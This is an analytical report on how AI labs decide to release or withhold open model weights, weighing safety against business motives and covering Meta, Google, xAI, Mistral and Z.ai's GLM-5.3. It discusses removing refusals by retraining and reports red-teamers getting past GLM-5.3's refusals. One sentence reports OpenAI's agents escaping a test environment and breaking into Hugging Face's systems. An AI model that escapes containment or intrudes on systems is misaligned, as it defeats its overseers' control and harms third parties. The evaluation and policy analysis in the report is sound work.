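On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a home computer with one consumer graphics processor. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and sell products built with it. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* describes the return to open models as an attempt to stay relevant after a failing AI strategy.

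Zuckerberg set out the reasoning in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words in which he called balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argued that superintelligence would be most dangerous in the hands of a few institutions, that people with competing interests keep one another in check, and that companies should therefore give everyone access to superintelligence. He also wrote that Meta would soon resume releasing some open models (quoted in Mion, 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*).

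This argument supports wide access more directly than open weights. Zuckerberg also promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power, and Meta could provide both without publishing any weights. But people who rely on a free service also depend on the company that runs it, and published weights would remove that dependence. If concentrated power is the main danger, publishing only older models addresses part of it.

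Platformer objected that Zuckerberg's essay had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the more pressing problem was whether people could control AI systems at all. Fortune (2026) quoted another critic, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who called for governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

The balance-of-power argument also fits some dangers better than others. Rival companies with similar models may well restrain one another. But someone planning to release a pathogen is not restrained by everyone else having the same model, unless others can use it to defend themselves in time. Meta had rated biology "high" in both of its main Muse Spark reports, so this was the danger Meta most needed to address in its argument.

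According to Axios, Zuckerberg promised that an independent board would have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them. Outsiders could check a release decision far more easily if the board approved the criteria before Meta tested the model and Meta published them. Zuckerberg made the promise two months before Meta opened Muse Spark, but Meta's announcement of that release does not mention the board.

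### What Meta published with the open weights

Meta released Muse Spark Open 66 days after the promise. The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and accepts text, images, audio and video. Riley (2026) explained in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta built it from version 1.2 and added safety training to make up for the absence of Meta's own guardrails.

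Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers safety in three short paragraphs. Meta wrote that the extra training had produced "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement gives no safety scores and mentions no retraining test. Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

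The April framework required a retraining test and an updated risk report for such a release. Meta's announcement did not make clear whether it had run the test, and Meta had yet to publish the full report on the day the weights became available to download. By October Meta was also citing a renamed framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the April requirements apply only to the extent that the newer framework kept them.

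The thresholds raise a harder question. Muse Spark 1.1 was already "high" in biology before safeguards, and nobody had retrained it to be dangerous. Muse Spark Open comes from a later version, which was presumably at least as capable. It therefore needed safeguards to get down to "moderate", and the only ones that come with the weights are those built into the model. There seem to be three ways it could have met the thresholds:

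- Meta counted the model's refusals as a sufficient safeguard.
- Meta's tests showed that the open version, even after retraining, was less dangerous than Muse Spark 1.1.
- The newer framework set different thresholds.

Each would mean something different for later releases. The first would confirm the looser reading of Meta's rules, under which a "high" model can qualify for open release because it usually refuses harmful requests. The second would be the strongest defence of the decision, but it would need an explanation, since extra safety training normally changes what a model is willing to do without removing its knowledge. Meta's filtering of Muse Spark's training data does not explain this, because the model still reached "high" in tests done after the filtering.

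OpenAI had published gpt-oss after concluding that it stayed below OpenAI's High level even when retrained, whereas Meta published a model closely related to one it had rated "high". The two companies define the level differently, so a model could be high by Meta's definition but not by OpenAI's.

People have been able to retrain Muse Spark Open with ready-made tools since the day it was released. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for further training, including reinforcement learning, the main method OpenAI had used to make gpt-oss more dangerous. Companies need such tools to adapt the model for legitimate uses, and attackers could have written their own. But Meta could hardly assume that nobody would retrain it.

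The model is easier to run than its size suggests. Meta demonstrated it on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so they just fit. Training a model of this size takes far more computing power than running it, so for now fewer people can remove its refusals than can use it. But if one of them shared a modified copy, anyone able to run the model could use it without the refusals.

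### Which explanation fits the change?

Meta's stated case that the release was safe relies on better safeguards, and these did improve. Between the first Muse Spark and version 1.1, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 25.2% to 0.5%, and Muse Spark Open was trained further after that. But those attackers could only send requests to the model, while anyone with the weights can also retrain it. Over the same months, the model's hacking ability rose enough for Meta to add a second "high" rating, and by publishing the weights Meta gave up monitoring and account bans. If danger was the main reason Meta withheld Muse Spark in April, it had more reason to withhold the successor in October, unless the new safeguards survive retraining.

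Another possibility is that strong open models from other companies had made the release less risky. By October, Chinese models were ahead in coding. According to Riley, Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, with GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 in between. However, coding scores are only a rough guide to how much a model could help a hacker, and Muse Spark Open did better than the Chinese models on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools. Its score of 89.2 was the highest of all the models Meta listed.

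The comparison with other open models is a better justification for the October release than an explanation of why Meta changed its decision. In April, Muse Spark already had no clear lead over the best open model in Meta's biology tests, yet Meta kept it closed. Meta's framework also measures danger against a world without general-purpose AI, so a rival's model should not lower the rating. Meta did not mention the comparison in its announcement, which stressed how capable the model was.

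The commercial explanation fits the dates better. Muse Spark was Meta's best model when Meta withheld it. By the time Meta released the weights of version 1.2, it had already launched version 1.3 and, three days earlier, Muse Wonder. Customers who wanted Meta's best model still had to pay for it. AI Frontiers had described this pattern a year earlier.

The Muse Spark Open licence lets developers adapt the model and include it in their own products for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. This condition affects companies that could undercut Meta's API with Meta's own model, whereas Llama's limit on monthly users affected Meta's rivals in consumer apps. The licence also forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

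Meta's promise in August to release the weights counts against a purely commercial explanation. Version 1.2 was then its newest model, Muse Wonder was two months away, and Meta was publicly prepared to give away something it had only just begun to sell. But Meta probably knew by then that a stronger model was coming, and it did not release the weights until that model was on sale. The extra safety training could also account for some of the delay.

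Politics gave Meta another reason to publish a model. Fortune (2026) described Zuckerberg's August publicity as emphasising a contest with Chinese rivals. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of that work to stay in the United States. Wang also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this. Welcoming them makes sense if the aim is to have the world build on American models, but would make less sense if Meta thought the weights gave a rival state a dangerous ability.

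Openness also set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes drawing this contrast as an aim of Zuckerberg's essay, and notes that both companies had asked the US government for help against rivals who train models on their output. These motives explain why Meta wanted a strong open model but not why it waited until October, since competition with China was already under way in April.

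European law is a weaker explanation. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, and Kitson suggested that the release took advantage of this. But the exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, whatever their licence. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that it stops "exactly where frontier models start". The exemption might help Meta with Glimmer, but Meta could hardly count on it for a model with 816 billion parameters and restrictions on commercial hosting.

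The evidence suggests that Meta was willing to release a strong model's weights for political reasons and to win developers, and that this became easier once Meta had a better model to sell. Safety training was a condition of the release, but nothing Meta announced shows that it was the reason for the change. That judgement could change if a retraining test showed that version 1.2 was safe to publish only because of the extra training.

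### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two versions of the new model, which Meta called its most capable. Developers could pay to use the standard version through the API, and subscribers to Meta's coding tool, Muse Code, could use the fuller version. Meta also plans to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for its personal assistant.

In a Bloomberg interview cited by Kitson, Wang gave security and performance as reasons for keeping such models closed, and said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology. "Security" could refer to misuse, theft by competitors or national security. "Performance" could mean that the model works properly only on Meta's own systems, or that Meta doesn't want to give rivals its best results. Neither reason comes with a threshold, so no test score would show that Muse Wonder had become safe enough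 to publish.

The part about the most advanced technology works more like a rule, but it depends on how a model ranks against Meta's other models and sets no fixed limit on danger. Suppose each new model is 10 points more dangerous than the last, and 60 points is too dangerous for open release. If Meta always publishes its second-best model, it will publish the 60-point model as soon as it has a 70-point one. The rule gives defenders some time by delaying each release by one generation, but it never prevents a release.

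The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reported that Zuckerberg had criticised other companies in September for "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous". Kitson saw a contrast with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. Zuckerberg's criticism is consistent with that decision if "releasing" a model means letting people use it, since anyone can pay for Muse Wonder. But by that standard OpenAI and Anthropic also release most of their models, so his criticism applies only to the models they let nobody else use.

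Meta's decision on Muse Spark 1.3 will be a simple test of how it now chooses which weights to release. In September, the company would not tell Constantin whether it would release that model's weights. Muse Wonder has since replaced it as Meta's best model, so Wang's rule no longer prevents a release. If Meta keeps version 1.3 closed, it will need a reason that did not apply to version 1.2.

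## What do Google, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese labs keep closed?

Meta now publishes a strong model only once it has a better one to sell. Other developers that share some of their weights seem to follow one of three rules: keep the largest models closed, publish a model after a delay, or publish it immediately but charge the large companies that host it. Few have stated their rule, so outsiders mostly infer it from what each company released and when.

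| Developer | Recent open-weight models | Recent closed models | Rule the pattern suggests | Has the developer stated it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 3 (March 2025), Gemma 4 (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 (2026) | Keep the largest | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (April 2025), Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | Keep the largest | No |
| xAI | Grok 2.5 (August 2025) | Grok 4 (July 2025), Grok 4.6 (2026) | Publish after a delay | Yes, Elon Musk has |
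| Mistral | Large 3 (December 2025), Small 4 (March 2026), Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | Medium 3 (May 2025), Large 4 (October 2026, at its announcement) | Unclear | No, only a general commitment to openness |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025), V4-Pro (2026) | No recent flagship | Publish everything | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025), Kimi K3 (July 2026) | No recent flagship | Publish, but charge large hosts | In its licence |
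| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | No recent flagship | Publish, since August after a delay | For GLM-5.3 only |

### Google and Alibaba keep their largest models

Google sells access to Gemini and publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models that draws on the same research. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters and can run on a single processor.

The technical report for the first Gemma models, from February 2024, comes closest to explaining how Google decides whether to release weights. Google acknowledged that it could not reverse the release, but expected a negligible effect on overall risk because people could already use larger systems. This argument considers only the risk that a release adds, so it would allow Google to publish any model less capable than those already available. Google also tested Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological,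 radiological and nuclear hazards with multiple-choice questions. It reported that this knowledge was low, but did not say what score would have stopped the release.

Google has loosened the licence for its Gemma models. Lambert notes that the terms for Gemma 1 to 3 let Google restrict use of the models remotely, a right that would be hard to enforce on someone else's computer. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has no such clause.

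Alibaba draws a similar line within its Qwen family. It has published many Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but sold Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, only as a service. The largest open Qwen3 model had 235 billion parameters, but in February 2026 Alibaba published a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion, so any size limit it has is not fixed.

Outsiders can only partly check this kind of rule. They can see which models are available to download and compare their scores with those of the closed models. But Google does not disclose Gemini's size, so they cannot tell whether it decides what to release by size, ability or commercial value. Neither Google nor Alibaba has stated a limit on what it will release, so a larger Gemma or an open Qwen Max model would not break any promise.

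### xAI and Mistral make promises with dates

Musk's promises about Grok are easier to check because he gave rough dates. On 11 March 2024, eleven days after suing OpenAI, he said that xAI would open-source Grok that week. On 17 March xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model it had announced four months earlier. xAI announced Grok-1.5 eleven days later.

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would publish the weights of each version once the next was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be mature, and Grok 2 to be published, within a few months. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 on 23 August, six months later, after it had launched Grok 4. The Grok 2.5 licence forbade using the model to train other companies' general-purpose models, a restriction that Grok-1's licence did not include.

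Musk kept both promises, the second somewhat late. xAI's delay in releasing weights grew from about four months for Grok-1 to a year for Grok 2. On the day Grok 2's weights were released, he said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, around February 2026. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, which runs to August 2026, includes no Grok models at all, so it doesn't show whether xAI kept that promise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, lists Grok 4.6, xAI's newest model by August 2026, among the leading proprietary models.

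Musk can decide when a model counts as "fully out", but anyone can check whether xAI has released the weights after "about six months". Neither condition depends on how dangerous a model is, so under Musk's rule xAI would publish a dangerous model on the same schedule as a harmless one.

Mistral, a French company that became known for its open weights, has twice changed direction on releasing them. It kept its first Mistral Large closed when it launched the model in February 2024. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2, but only for research and non-commercial use. Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2* that businesses had to use the company's paid API. Mistral kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025 but hinted that a large open model would arrive within weeks.

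That model, Mistral Large 3, came out on 2 December 2025 (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 3.0* release record). This time the licence let businesses use the weights. In March 2026 the company published Small 4, "continuing our commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI" (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026). Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters, followed on 29 April under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, according to the model directory labindex.

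By spring 2026 Mistral was releasing the weights of its small, medium and large models. In October it announced Mistral Large 4 without releasing the weights. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reported that they were still unavailable on 17 October. Mistral may only have delayed them, or it may have returned to withholding weights as it did in 2024. Its commitment to openness names no models or dates, so it is consistent with either. The obvious motive for the closed releases is to sell access to its best model, and Mistral has not attributed them to danger.

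### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their flagships

The leading Chinese start-ups release the weights of models that Google and Alibaba would keep closed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek would not become closed. He said that a closed model would give even OpenAI only a temporary lead, and that publishing was more a matter of culture than of business and helped to attract talent. The policy is clear, but it allows no exceptions, so it isn't a criterion for deciding which models to release.

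Z.ai (Zhipu AI) gave a more commercial reason for publishing GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It advertised the MIT licence as "no regional limits, technical access without borders", as quoted by SemiAnalysis. One day earlier, the US government had limited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Z.ai must have planned the release before then, but the restriction showed foreign customers why they might want weights that nobody could take away.

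These companies have published much less about safety tests than about performance. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but didn't publish a detailed safety assessment until September, in *Nature*. The assessment found that R1 by itself was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with a filtering system around it, which people who download the weights may not use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became available to download. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Defenders can still use the results of such a test as a warning, but they come too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

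Moonshot has started to charge for some uses of its weights. The licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires companies that sell the model as a hosted service to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Meta put a similar condition on Muse Spark Open. Lambert explains that developers use these conditions to get a share of the revenue when other companies resell their models.

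A revenue limit keeps hosting companies from undercutting the developer with the developer's own model. It barely affects researchers, small companies and people who run the model for themselves, and it does not affect hackers, since they do not need a hosting agreement.

Anyone can read such a licence and confirm that the weights are available, but outsiders usually can't see whether the hosts have signed agreements or what they pay. Lambert says almost nobody complies with the rules about displaying a model's name, and few of these custom terms have been tested in court.

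DeepSeek has kept the MIT licence and raised its prices instead. On 16 August 2026 it increased its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Because the weights are open, customers can move to another host or run the model themselves, which limits how much DeepSeek can charge.

### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

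On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

Z.ai was worried about hacking. It had built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on practical tasks, including finding security flaws, and wrote on its *GLM-5.3* model page that the model's ability to find them "developed faster than we expected". The page compares GLM-5.3's results with those of other models. Mythos 5, in the last column, is the version of Claude that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

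| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming known flaws (CyberGym, %) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| Turning flaws into attacks on hardened software (ExploitBench, %) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| Attacks built within six hours, out of 869 tasks (ExploitGym) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them. This gap favours defence, because defenders can fix a flaw once they have found it, while attackers also have to exploit it. But GLM-5.3's biggest improvement over its predecessor was in exploitation.

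During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals come with the weights. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. It can enforce that limit on its own service, but not on people who download the model, unless the published weights lack those abilities. The model page does not mention a weakened version.

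Z.ai did delay the release. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical article, records that on 18 August the weights were missing from Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope. They were public by early September. It is harder to check what Z.ai learned in between, because the model page gives performance scores but no results from the security assessments. Z.ai had committed to a date and named a danger, but it did not say what finding would have made it wait longer.

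Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the model, under the MIT licence while it was still holding back the full model's weights. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai's competitors objected before the weights were released. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

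Anthropic published the most detailed criticism on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete working attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview had first done in April. They also posed as attackers in simulated tests and used simple techniques to try to get round the model's refusals. These worked 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, but never against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

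Anthropic sells competing models, so its word alone would not be conclusive, but other testers agree about the model's ability. On 17 September, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own scores show an increase of the same size.

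The finding about weak refusals is less important than it looks, because retraining could have removed stronger ones too. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a recent study that found no current method of tamper-proofing a model withstands every attack. Stronger refusals would at most have slowed unskilled attackers for a while. The comparison with Claude is also uneven, because Claude is closed and can have filters around it.

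One reply is that critics exaggerate the threat. DeepLearning.AI's article cited a July test of Kimi K3 run jointly by the US and UK government institutes. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. The result is reassuring about K3 but provides little evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for K3.

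Z.ai argued for publishing because small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools, and a few closed-model companies should not control those tools. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. Hugging Face is a good example of this need. After OpenAI's agents broke in, the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because its questions had triggered closed models' safety filters.

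That example supports having capable open models in general, but it doesn't show that defenders needed GLM-5.3's stronger attacking skills. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job with less than half of GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench. Defenders sometimes need to build an attack to prove that a flaw is serious, but a company can give vetted defenders that ability without publishing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software that way. The drawback, as Z.ai pointed out, is that the company chooses who counts as a defender.

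Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells the chips that open models run on, wants the United States to develop more of these models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which sells closed models, favours more caution. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argued that the clearest benefit of open models is preventing a concentration of power, which is a reason to accept some of the risk they add.

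There is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 gave the public a considerably better hacking tool than any earlier open model, but none of these tests measured how many real attacks it has enabled or prevented. Z.ai gave defenders only two weeks' head start, compared with the roughly five months between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's report. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a UK government study, found that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, which is consistent with that five-month interval.

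### Are the Chinese labs starting to hold back?

In October Lambert wrote that people in the industry were asking what had happened to Moonshot and Z.ai since their summer releases. Two or three months without a release is weak evidence that either company is withholding a finished model. On Lambert's timeline, four months passed between Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, and a year between Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

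The licences are better evidence of a change. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell the model. Two months later, it released GLM-5.3 under a custom licence that requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. That threshold covers the largest technology companies and few others. Reviewing them could reduce misuse through their services, because they host models for millions of customers. But they would be an odd group to single out if the aim were to prevent hacking, because they have their own security teams and a reputation to lose.

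Companies now also announce open models before they are ready to release the weights. Mozilla's ranking of the ten best models on 1 September has a separate category for "weights promised, not shipped". Such a promise lets a company get the attention of an open release while it is still the only one selling access to the model. It also gives outsiders a date after which they can fairly ask where the weights are.

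## Do safety concerns or business interests better explain the decisions?

Either safety concerns or business interests could explain most decisions to withhold weights. For example, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and said it needed the time for security work, but the delay also kept other companies from hosting the model and competing with Z.ai. The useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the two explanations predict different behavior.

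### What each explanation predicts

| Situation | If safety limits decide | If business interests decide |
|---|---|---|
| A developer withholds a model | The model has crossed a stated level of danger | The developer can sell access to it |
| A later model is equally capable | The developer keeps it closed unless it has new safeguards or evidence | The developer may open it once a better model is on sale |
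| Rivals publish equally capable models | A developer that judges marginal risk can now publish too | The developer stays closed while the model earns money or contains secrets |
| A model trails the leaders | The developer publishes it if it is below the limit | The developer publishes it if that helps another product |

A third view is that both explanations are true but predict the same decision about a company's most capable model, which is usually both its most dangerous and its easiest to sell. On this view, they should predict different decisions only for old, weak or specialised models. Most of the public argument is about the newest models, which provide the least evidence for telling the two explanations apart.

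Both explanations also have versions that nobody can test. A lab may sincerely worry about a model without having stated a limit against which to check its decision. "Business interests" can explain almost any release if the term covers profit from selling access, goodwill from giving it away, and fear of bad publicity. The commercial explanation is worth testing only if it predicts who will do what, with leaders closing their best models and companies that trail or sell something else opening theirs.

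### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer pays for training once and then pays for computing each time someone uses the model. Suppose training costs $100 million and serving costs $1 per million tokens. If the developer charges $3 per million and sells 100 trillion tokens, it has $200 million left after serving costs and makes a profit of $100 million. If it publishes the weights, other companies can host the model without paying for the training. If they charge $1.20, the developer has to match them. It then has $20 million left after serving costs on the same sales and loses $80 million overall.

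Developers have the most training costs to recover on their largest models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 13 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as the larger gpt-oss model, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. It also estimates that Alibaba used about three times as much for the closed Qwen3-Max as for its largest open Qwen3 model.

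Publishing weights doesn't destroy all income from an API, because many customers would rather pay than run a model themselves. In a developer survey that Mozilla reported, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common difficulty was the cost of computing and infrastructure. Still, the leading closed labs could lose a great deal of income. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, then running at more than $65 billion a year.

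Other companies gain when models are free. A chip maker such as NVIDIA sells processors to whoever runs a model, and a customer who pays nothing for the model has more to spend on processors. A cloud provider can charge for hosting a model that someone else paid to train. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models this way, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, can use outsiders' improvements in its own products.

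A developer that trails the leaders loses less by publishing its weights, since it could not charge as much anyway. For Chinese companies, publishing weights also helps address customers' security concerns. Fortune (2026) noted that customers can run these companies' models locally instead of sending data to China.

Customers may also fear losing access to an American model. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Claude models. Anthropic disabled both worldwide because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

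### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag in time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the calculation as

lag = *D* − *T*,

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time scored 60. The formula shows how old the open model's level of ability is, and nobody can know how long open models will take to reach today's best closed model until one does.

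Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its own index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The scores are imprecise, and Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159.

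Mozilla favours open models, but its estimate is similar. It used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. It found a lag of about 4.4 months. The closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months, so at any moment they could handle tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. In Mozilla's data the open models' horizon doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Epoch's two measurements show the gap widening slightly.

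The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from outside hosts that run open models badly. In hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

If labs withhold weights for safety, the lag is roughly how long withholding delays public access to equally capable models. A few months' delay can be valuable if defenders use it to fix software, but it doesn't justify keeping a model closed for years on the grounds of marginal risk. A lab that cared only about marginal risk could release a model's weights once others had released an equally capable one.

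GPT-4 is a good test of whether safety concerns explain these decisions. The version launched in March 2023 scored about 126 on Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 141 for the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI considered safe to publish. General ability is only a rough guide to danger, but it is hard to see what harm releasing GPT-4's weights could now add. Epoch still lists the model as available only through an API.

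GPT-4 is so old that it is probably not worth much in sales either. OpenAI may want to keep the model's design secret, or see no reason to spend staff time preparing it for release. The case is strong evidence that marginal risk is not why GPT-4 is still closed, but weaker evidence that revenue is the reason.

During the lag, a business can charge for abilities that nobody can download. After that, it competes with free weights on price and service, and it might publish the model to win developers, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open. Meta waited until it had a better model to sell, as we would expect if business interests drove the decision.

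### The letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 the argument turned to whether the US government should restrict open weights. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had earlier drafted rules against Chinese open models, but colleagues who feared the rules would stifle innovation had blocked them. Some of those colleagues had since left, Chinese models had improved, and support for a ban was growing.

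On 24 July, 25 companies and groups, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter against such restrictions. The signatories conceded in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Their best argument is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many teams will find more flaws than a few companies can. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

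The companies that signed the open-weights letter had clear commercial interests. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promoted the letter, and NVIDIA gains from open models whoever makes them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but Meta, which also signed, had opened a paid API for the closed Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks earlier.

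OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these closed-model leaders had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google later signed, and the list grew to more than 200 names. The two companies' signatures are weak evidence about their own release decisions, because the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model.

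Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A ban on US businesses using Chinese models would not stop criminals, he wrote, and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He asked for three other measures:

- Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- Stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.
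- Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

His best argument was that tests should settle whether a model helps attackers or defenders more. He expected attackers to have the advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while defences would take years. The letter's argument about defenders is much more convincing for software.

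The first two of these measures would also help Anthropic commercially by slowing its Chinese competitors. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is consistent with Amodei's position, since such restrictions need not include a ban on open weights. Mandatory testing would bind Anthropic too, and the company spoke against a ban that would probably have increased its sales. But Anthropic gave up little by doing so, because so much of the industry opposed the ban.

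### What the US government decided

The US government had favoured open-weight models before. O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* that the Biden administration saw no need to restrict them for the time being. Reuters reported in *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) that President Trump's plan called on developers to make them freely available.

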